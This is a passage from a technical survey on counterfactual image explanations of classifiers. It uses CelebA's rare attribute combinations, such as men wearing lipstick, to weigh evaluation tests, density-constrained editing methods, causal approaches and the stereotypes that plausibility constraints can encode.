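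*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem on coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset, each digit had its own range of hues, except for 1 percent of images with a random hue. Classifiers trained on it identified 90.7 percent of digits correctly when tested on images whose hue didn't depend on the digit, compared with 99.2 percent for classifiers trained on independent hues. Repeating the unusual images during training, to make the two attributes independent, raised the first figure to 96.7 percent. The biased classifiers still ranked the editing models in nearly the same order, so they may be good enough for comparing models even when they're unreliable on a single image.

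Doing the same with CelebA would mean showing each image of a man in lipstick about 73 times, including any images of women mislabeled as men. A simpler precaution is to run the attribute classifiers on real photographs of the rare combination first. If they misclassify those, a person should label the edited images instead.

### Looking up a combination that isn't there

A count of zero is more informative when the combination has only two or three attributes, but it still can't show that the combination is impossible. If CelebA were a random sample of 202,599 independent photographs, a count of zero would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the combination occurred in fewer than about one in 67,500 photographs. But the photographs show only 10,177 people. For a lasting trait such as baldness, it makes more sense to count people, which gives a limit of about one in 3,400 people. That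 limit applies only to the celebrities from whom the dataset was drawn, and millions of people could have a combination that never appears in it.

### Editing nothing, and undoing an edit

Other tests check the editor itself and don't require photographs of the desired result. Monteiro and colleagues derived three such tests from properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Here $F(x,a,a')$ is the image the editor returns when asked to change the attributes of $x$ from $a$ to $a'$, and $d$ is the distance between images.

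$$\text{Composition}=d\big(x,F(x,a,a)\big)$$

$$\text{Reversibility}=d\big(x,F(F(x,a,a'),a',a)\big)$$

Composition measures how much the image changes when no change is requested. Reversibility measures how much of the original is lost when an edit is made and then undone. Both should be zero, although for reversibility this assumes that the edit can be undone exactly. Effectiveness measures whether an edited attribute has the requested value, according to an attribute classifier, so the classifier's mistakes can make this measurement wrong.

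An editor that always returns the original image gets perfect composition and reversibility, so *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) warns against calling an editor the best unless it leads on composition, reversibility and effectiveness. Improving one score can also worsen another. On CelebA-HQ, Monteiro and colleagues used a model that describes each face with 42 sets of latent variables. When edits kept all 42 from the photograph, the composition distance (lower is better) was 3.7 and the effectiveness score for smiling was 0.85 out of 1. Keeping only eight raised effectiveness to 0.93 but increased the composition distance to 20.9.

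The coloured digits show how missing attribute combinations affect an editor. These results are for one type of autoencoder, used to change the digit while keeping its hue. Separate classifiers, trained on data where hue was independent of the digit, checked the edits.

| Training images | Error in hue after the edit | Composition distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hue independent of digit | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Each digit has its own range of hues | 10.4 | 10.8 |
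| The same, but 1% have a random hue | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| The same, with unusual images repeated | 2.2 | 7.8 |

The hue errors are percentages of the full range. A few exceptions removed most of the error, which is encouraging for combinations that are rare but present in the data. But men in lipstick make up only about 0.27 percent of CelebA, and their labels are much less reliable.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests checking a joint edit by making the changes one at a time and comparing the result with the image produced by making them all at once. If an edit adds lipstick and then removes a beard, the intermediate image has both, a combination with only about 69 examples in CelebA's training split. A fault in that image could carry over into the final one, and the comparison might reveal it.

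Researchers still use these tests with diffusion models. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines all three and uses pixel differences to measure composition and reversibility. Xia and colleagues omit composition because it is ill-defined under classifier-free guidance. None of the tests measures rarity, so a perfect editor would pass them all even if the edit produced a rare combination, such as a man wearing lipstick.

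### What people change when they make the edit

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread. The students saw the wrong and right labels and used a drawing tool to help the program label each digit correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. Another five participants edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas. The researchers then ran four counterfactual methods on the same images.

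People made larger changes to the digits than three of the four methods, including the group told to change as little as possible. The exception was Revise, which searches an autoencoder's latent space. The students' digits also scored well on most measures of how typical they were of the correct class:

| Measure, on digits | People | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's mean confidence in the correct label (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.66 |
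| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Local-outlier score (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Value as training examples for another classifier (higher is better) | 50.1 | 49.3 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make meaningful changes that bring an image closer to a typical member of the class. The difference in classifier confidence is large, but two of the other differences are small, and Revise did much better on the local-outlier score. The comparison may also favor people because the researchers averaged all the participants' edits of each digit into one image before scoring it, which smooths out individual quirks and could make the result look more typical.

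If people treated faces the same way, someone asked to change a prediction from "male" to "female" might edit the hair, makeup and jaw together. That combination would be more common than a man in lipstick, but the edit would show less about how lipstick alone affects the prediction. This is only a guess, because nobody in this experiment edited faces.

### Do people judge by the data or by their own expectations?

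People's ratings of counterfactuals don't seem to match closeness to the training data very well. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactuals from three tabular datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings for plausibility, satisfaction and three other qualities. The researchers compared these ratings with seven automatic measures, including the average distance to the five nearest training examples.

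Across all the counterfactuals, the correlation between that distance and the combined rating was below 0.1 in absolute value. The best measure, which compares the distance to the target class with the distance to other classes, had a correlation of only 0.31. Distance to the training data was clearly related to some ratings for mushrooms, but no measure was reliably related to any rating for heart disease. Combining the measures didn't reliably predict the ratings either.

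This result is tentative for three reasons. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations within each one. All the counterfactuals came from Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which already pulls them towards typical examples, so there may have been few very implausible ones to rate. Participants also judged whether the explanation was plausible, not whether such a mushroom or patient could exist.

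Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Delaney and colleagues report that people in experiments by Forster and colleagues rated one method's counterfactuals as more typical and realistic than those from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method. They also report that Kuhl and colleagues found no evidence that people could distinguish counterfactuals made with a density requirement from those made without one.

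The doodles hint that people rely instead on their knowledge of the object. The original artists had only 20 seconds, so some drawings were unfinished. When the classifier misclassified an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, participants added the missing parts. They had no way of knowing how often the training drawings were incomplete, so they were presumably using what they knew about pizzas.

People's expectations about faces could differ from CelebA in the same way. Someone who often sees drag performers may find a photograph of a man in lipstick unremarkable, although such images are rare in the dataset. Someone who has never met a man who wears lipstick may call the same photograph fake. If people are asked only whether an image is plausible, their answers can't be used to separate these reactions from judgements about the quality of the edit.

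A better test would mix edited and real photographs of men in lipstick, then ask raters whether someone has altered each picture and how often they would expect to see a person like this. If raters call the real photographs altered as often as the edited ones, they are probably reacting to the combination rather than to flaws in the editing.

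## Should counterfactuals be kept inside the training distribution, and how is it done?

Checking an edit afterwards can show that it produced a rare combination of attributes, but many methods try to prevent this by building plausibility into the search for a counterfactual. Researchers disagree about whether they should, because a constraint strict enough to exclude unrealistic images will usually also exclude rare combinations that do occur, such as men wearing lipstick.

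### Searching where density is high

A normalizing flow is a reversible network, like Glow, that gives every input an exact density. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, use one in a method called PLACE. An autoencoder turns the photograph into a code $z$, and the method adjusts that code to minimise

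$$\lambda_1\max\{0.5+\epsilon-p(y'\mid G(z')),0\}+\lambda_2\lVert z'-z\rVert_2-\lambda_3\log p_F(z'\mid y')+\lambda_4\,\text{LPIPS}(x,G(z')).$$

The first term is zero once the classifier's probability for the target label reaches $0.5+\epsilon$, which is 55 percent in the CelebA experiments. The second and fourth keep the result close to the original in the latent space and in a neural network's features (LPIPS). The third favors codes with high density $p_F$ among images of the target class.

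They compared PLACE with two other methods that search an autoencoder's latent space. All three flipped every prediction of a smile classifier on CelebA:

| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Log density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITY | 0.244 | 105.0 | −2,210 |
| Revise | 0.952 | 442.7 | −1,909 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.3 | −1,951 |

Revise had the highest density and by far the worst images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with likelihood. The density measure should have favoured PLACE, because it came from the same flow that had guided PLACE's search. PLACE did have the highest density of the three methods on handwritten digits. Lenkiewicz and colleagues leave a comparison with diffusion methods to future work.

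If PLACE had to change a man's label to "female", the density term would push the search to change his jaw, hair and stubble as well as his lips, as any density condition on the target class does. The term is weighted heavily. The difference in log density between CLARITY and PLACE adds a penalty of about 519 units in the formula, close to the 550 for giving the target label zero probability. The likely result is a woman's face in lipstick, which can't show the effect of the lipstick alone.

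CounterFlow, the method by Sevellec and colleagues, starts from a definition that requires a minimum density, but it never calculates one. It trains a network to carry images from one class to another. For each training image $x_0$, it finds the most similar image $x_1$ in a random batch from the target class, using an autoencoder's codes to judge similarity. The network $v$ sees a point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$ on the straight line between them and learns the direction of travel:

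$$\lVert v(x_t,t,y_0,y_1)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2+\lambda\,t\,\text{CE}\big(f(x_t+\delta v),y_1\big).$$

The second term, a classification loss, pushes the image towards the target label more strongly near the end of the path. To make a counterfactual, the method starts from a photograph and follows the network's directions for 40 small steps.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, every CounterFlow counterfactual got the intended label, and the FID against real images of the target class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for a GAN-based method. Choosing the training pairs at random gave slightly worse results. Sevellec and colleagues haven't tested CounterFlow on faces, and their largest images were 32 by 32 pixels.

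They also looked at the intermediate images. In most of their examples, the label flipped early, and the later changes made the image a more convincing example of the new class. When a man's face is edited towards "female", for example, the label might flip when his lips redden, before his hair grows long and his jaw narrows. Someone who saw only the last image couldn't tell which change had flipped the label. Looking at the image where the label flips would help, but the network learned the intermediate steps from blends of two pictures, so that image may be off the manifold.

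### Replacing unusual features

PIECE, which Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, introduced, looks for features of an image that would be unusual in the target class and replaces them with ordinary ones. The features are the values in the classifier's last internal layer. For each one, the method models its distribution among the training images that the classifier assigns to the target class:

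$$p(x_i)=(1-\theta_i)\,\mathbf 1[x_i=0]+\theta_i f_i(x_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probability that the feature is active, and $f_i$ is a curve fitted to its values when it is active. A value is exceptional if the model assigns a probability below 5 percent to values that extreme. PIECE changes exceptional values to their expected ones if this favours the target class, and then searches a GAN for an image with the new features.

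Suppose one feature were active exactly when a face has lipstick, and another exactly when it has a moustache. About 19 percent of the CelebA faces not marked "Male" have no lipstick, so bare lips aren't exceptional for a woman. PIECE would therefore not add lipstick when changing a man's face to "female", but it would remove his moustache, because almost no face labelled female has one. If a man already wore lipstick and the target were "male", PIECE would remove the lipstick, which appears on only 0.65 percent of faces with that label. Real features respond to mixtures of things, so the edits in an actual run would be less clear-cut.

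Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 163 handwritten digits and 60 CIFAR-10 photographs. On the digits, the classifier's average confidence in the new label was 0.99, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for four other methods. This overstates the difference in plausibility, because two of those methods stop as soon as the label flips. More convincingly, a simple classifier trained only on PIECE's digits reached 69 percent of the accuracy it reached when trained on the original data, compared with 35 to 44 percent for the other methods' digits. On the photographs, PIECE's IM1 was barely better than the others' (1.15 against 1.17 and 1.21).

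### Keeping a range of counterfactuals

A weighted sum such as PLACE's settles in advance how much plausibility is worth. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* avoids this by minimising three quantities separately:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big(f_{\text{gan}}(\delta),\;f_{\text{adv}}(\delta),\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\big).$$

The search alters AttGAN's attribute inputs by $\delta$ and measures three quantities for each edit. The first is low when the GAN's discriminator rates the new image as realistic, and the second is low when the edit strongly affects the classifier. An evolutionary algorithm tries 5,000 edits and keeps those that no other edit beats on all three quantities.

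The researchers applied this to a man/woman classifier and a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen. The discriminator generally scored small changes with a strong effect as implausible. The plausible counterfactuals tended to add glasses or a smile. The researchers counted attributes in the training data and found that most faces with any combination of blond hair, glasses and a smile were women's, so the search may have exploited that association. These results come from one photograph and one small classifier, trained on fewer than 1,000 images, so the trade-off may differ elsewhere.

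The search couldn't add lipstick because it isn't among AttGAN's 13 attributes, which are listed in *Plausible Counterfactuals*, the earlier version of this work. With a GAN that can edit lipstick, the method could return one face with only lipstick added and others with lipstick and longer hair, each with its own plausibility score. The investigator could then keep the first face while knowing that the discriminator scored it as less realistic.

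### Deciding what else should change

A causal model specifies which attributes affect which others. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) uses the example of making a person look older. Age affects hair colour, so the hair may turn grey. Age doesn't affect gender, but in the paper's face dataset 71 percent of the young people are female and 66 percent of the old people are male. An editor that follows these correlations may turn an ageing woman into a man.

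Their method trains a generator whose internal connections follow a causal diagram that the user supplies. In their example faces, ageing edits preserved gender and often added grey hair, while two comparison methods sometimes changed the gender. For a numerical test, they used coloured digits in which larger digits were less likely to have a blue bar above them. According to their theory, changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should remove the bar at least 66 percent of the time. Their method reached that rate, but three others didn't.

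Pan and Bareinboim also proved that labelled photographs almost never determine what the edited image should be, and that adding a causal diagram isn't enough either. The diagram can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose 20 of 100 young people have grey hair, and 40 of the 100 will have it when they are old. At most 20 of those 40 were already grey, so between 20 and 40 must come from the 80 who weren't. A young person without grey hair therefore has a 25 to 50 percent chance of going grey. An editor that never adds grey hair is wrong, but these data can't determine whether the right figure is 30 or 45 percent.

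For lipstick, a sensible causal diagram would have an arrow from gender to lipstick, because convention influences who wears it, and no arrow back. Adding lipstick to a man therefore leaves his gender unchanged, and the correct output is a man in lipstick, however rare such images are in CelebA. So a causal model specifies which other changes are legitimate, but it doesn't keep edits in the dense part of the distribution. The generator still has to produce the image, and the theoretical guarantee covers only the labelled attributes that the user chooses to protect, so the man's jaw could soften as long as the "Male" label stayed the same.

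*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* uses causal ideas without a diagram of named attributes. Its method, CECAS, splits the classifier's internal features into a causal part, which should determine the label, and a spurious part. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone, and the search penalises any change in its output from $z$ to $z'$:

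$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\mathcal L(F(x'),y')+\alpha\,\mathcal L_S(z,z').$$

$F$ is the original classifier with a diffusion model in front of it to remove adversarial noise. On CelebA-HQ, CECAS flipped 97.9 percent of smile predictions, compared with 77.5 percent for ACE and 90.0 percent for DiME. For age predictions, the figures were 96.2 percent for CECAS, 63.5 percent for ACE and 94.6 percent for DiME.

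The method splits a gender classifier's features into causal and spurious parts without requiring anyone to specify which features are truly causal. If it puts lipstick in the spurious part, it discourages the search from changing lipstick. But training also pushes features that strongly influence the label into the causal part, and lipstick predicts "Male" better than any other CelebA attribute, so lipstick could end up there instead.

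*Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing* (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026) uses named attributes. It learns a causal diagram from CelebA's labels and allows edits only in regions linked to direct causes of the target. For smiles, it changed 1.63 attributes on average, compared with 2.94 for ACE. The diagram is doubtful, though. It has grey hair causing youth, whereas Pan and Bareinboim have age causing grey hair, and it lists double chins among the influences on smiling. The paper also describes masking double chins for editing in one passage and excluding them in another. Such errors affect any method that relies on the direction of the diagram's arrows.

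### The case for staying inside

The best argument for keeping counterfactuals inside the training distribution is that an explanation should describe how the classifier treats the images it will receive. If those images resemble CelebA, few will show men in lipstick. But this argument supports staying inside the distribution of images the classifier receives in use, which may not match the training distribution. CelebA contains celebrities, and the mix of faces in a shop's camera footage or a passport office's photos may be very different.

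Another argument is that people find ordinary alternatives easier to believe. Kenny and Keane take their rule from psychology. When people are told that a man died in a car crash after taking an unusual route home, they tend to undo the exception and say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route. But the ratings Liedeker and colleagues collected had little relation to how close the counterfactuals were to the training data, so it's unclear how much a density constraint makes them more believable.

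Staying inside also reduces the distortions that come from extrapolation, although it can favour unintended changes such as the softened jaw.

### The same disagreement over Shapley values

Researchers have already had this argument about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among a model's input features. The calculation needs the model's output when only some features are known, and someone has to decide how to fill in the rest. One option is to draw the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ from the whole dataset, whatever the known features $x_S$ are. The other is to draw them from examples that share the known features:

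$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The independent version creates plenty of men in lipstick. The conditional version creates about as many as the data contain.

A toy classifier shows why the choice matters. It receives two CelebA labels, lipstick and "Male", and outputs 1 for "attractive" if there is lipstick and 0 otherwise. It ignores "Male" completely. Over the whole dataset its average output is 0.47, but for men it is only 0.0065. For a man without lipstick, the Shapley values have to explain the drop from 0.47 to 0:

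| How missing values are filled in | Credit to lipstick | Credit to "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | −0.47 | 0 |
| Conditionally | −0.24 | −0.23 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, object to results like the second row because they credit a feature that the model doesn't use. They argue that an explanation should intervene on the model's inputs, which means filling in the missing ones independently. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue the reverse in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, objecting that independent filling tests the model on unrealistic inputs and can hide its implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. The toy classifier, for example, rejects nearly every man, but a score of zero for "Male" hides this.

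Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. Independent filling worked better in their credit-scoring example, while conditional filling worked better in their biological discovery example. Both rows of the table are correct. The first shows which input the function uses, and the second shows what the label "Male" tells us about the output.

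Similarly, a counterfactual that adds only lipstick to a face tests whether the classifier uses lipstick, while one that also adds the features that usually accompany lipstick shows how the output differs between ordinary kinds of face.

### What a plausible edit can't show

If every woman in a dataset wears lipstick and no man does, Artelt and Hammer's theorem implies that a classifier that uses only the lips would get the same counterfactuals as one that uses only the jaw. The two classifiers give different outputs only for men in lipstick and women without it, and the constraint forbids edits that produce those faces.

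CelebA has about 23,000 images of women without lipstick, so removing lipstick from a woman's face doesn't create a rare combination of attributes. Let $s(m,l)$ be a classifier's average "female" score, where $m$ is 1 for faces marked "Male" and $l$ is 1 for faces with lipstick. Removing lipstick from women estimates $s(0,1)-s(0,0)$. The edit would change the output of a classifier that relies on the lips but not one that relies on the jaw, so an investigator can tell them apart.

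What this edit can't provide is $s(1,1)$, the score for men in lipstick. If the effects of gender and lipstick simply added up, it would be

$$s(1,1)=s(1,0)+s(0,1)-s(0,0),$$

but a deep network need not work that way. It might ignore lipstick on a face with a beard, or respond to it more strongly. Anyone who wants to know has to test men in lipstick.

Classifiers often do worst on rare groups. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its accuracy was 95.8 percent on average but 30.6 percent on the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. That group is almost certainly blond men, who had 1,387 training images, while each of the other groups had more than 11,000. An explanation restricted to common faces could accurately describe how this classifier usually behaves and still miss this failure.

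Their remedy deliberately moves towards rare combinations. It finds the validation images on which the classifier does worst, then edits the internal features of ordinary training images so that retraining the final layer on the edited features improves results on those validation images. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 89.2 percent, while the average fell to 90.6. For a related classifier, Yazdan Parast and colleagues used a diffusion model to turn the edited features into pictures. In their examples, blond women became blond men, and non-blond men became non-blond women. Both resulting combinations were rare in the version of CelebA they built for the test, so a density constraint would have discouraged these edits. However, the edits were meant to improve training, so the pictures don't explain individual predictions.

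CECAS provides more direct evidence that a constraint can hide a classifier's dependence on spurious features. The flip rate fell steadily as the researchers increased $\alpha$, and with it the penalty on changing those features. They conclude that shortcuts had driven many of the earlier flips. They acknowledge that a classifier may rely on spurious features but say that changing them often doesn't give a meaningful explanation. However, the flips that disappeared are the useful ones for someone trying to find shortcuts. The penalty may also have made the search harder in general, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the classifier relied on shortcuts.

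### When rarity becomes a rule

PIECE calls unusual features "exceptional" and changes them to be "normal". This is harmless for a badly written digit, but in a photograph of a man in lipstick, the same rule treats the lipstick as an anomaly to correct, because few men in CelebA wear it. Similarly, C-VCE leaves beards off women, which Oueslati and colleagues counted as a success. Both examples turn a fact about who appears in a collection of celebrity photographs into a rule about how men and women may look.

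People who use the explanation may never learn the rule exists. If a method can't add lipstick to men, none of its counterfactuals will show a man with lipstick added, and a reader might conclude that lipstick doesn't affect the classifier's output for men. If someone adds the counterfactuals to the training set for the next classifier, that set will contain even more faces that fit the stereotype.

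An investigator can reasonably decline to draw conclusions about men in lipstick because the data include too few of them, without implying anything about whether such men are realistic. The objection applies when a method silently blocks the edit, or when its designers call the result implausible without saying that they mean rare in CelebA.

Tan and colleagues argue that stereotypes arise from treating correlations as causes, and that restricting edits to direct causes reduces them, but their results give this little support where gender is involved. For heavy makeup, their causal method and ACE both changed an average of 5.18 attributes. They also report disparate impact, the rate of a prediction in one group divided by its rate in another, where 1 means equal rates. For heavy makeup and gender, it was 0.020 with their method and 0.019 with ACE, so one group still received the prediction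 about 50 times as often as the other. For high cheekbones and age, it rose from 2.37 with ACE to 2.52 with their method, which is farther from equality, although they count the higher number as better.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues' answer suggests a compromise for counterfactuals, where whether they should stay inside the training distribution depends on the purpose of the explanation. The obvious rule would be to keep them inside it when advising a person or describing typical behaviour, and to let them leave it when auditing what the classifier depends on.

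Advice doesn't fit this scheme well. Tan and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose visa photograph has been rejected. The applicant needs to know what they can change, and density is a poor guide to that. Few men in CelebA wear lipstick, though a man can put it on in a minute. Young faces are common in CelebA, but no applicant can become 20 years younger. A density constraint may also add changes to the advice that make the face more typical but don't affect the decision. It would be better to list the changes a person can make and use causal knowledge to work out their consequences.

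The constraint is best suited to describing typical behaviour. The density should come from the images that the classifier will receive, and the description should list the groups it leaves out. Otherwise, a reader could assume that an accurate account of common faces also covers the blond men whom the classifier usually gets wrong.

An audit has to allow rare attribute combinations but exclude artifacts such as smeared mouths and double exposures. A density threshold can't separate the two, so the auditor has to rely on control edits, people's judgement of artifacts and, where they exist, real photographs of the combination.

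The purposes also overlap. An applicant might receive an explanation as advice and later use it as evidence of discrimination. Reporting how rare the edited combination is would let later readers judge whether the explanation suits their own purpose. CelebA's labels give these figures for five edits, with only gender and the edited attribute taken into account:

| Edit | Images with the resulting labels | Change in frequency |
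|---|---|---|
| Remove a moustache from a man | about 61,600 | 9 times more common |
| Remove lipstick from a woman | about 23,000 | 4 times rarer |
| Add blond hair to a man | 1,387 | 48 times rarer |
| Add lipstick to a man | about 545 | 150 times rarer |
| Add a moustache to a woman | about 3 | about 30,000 times rarer |

The lipstick figures are for the whole dataset and the others for the training split. A useful report would also name the attributes counted and estimate how many labels are wrong, which matters most in the last two rows. The meaning of a flipped prediction depends on the row. If removing lipstick from a woman flips the prediction, the result can be checked against thousands of real photographs, but for adding a moustache to a woman there are only about three, and those may all be mislabelled photographs of men.
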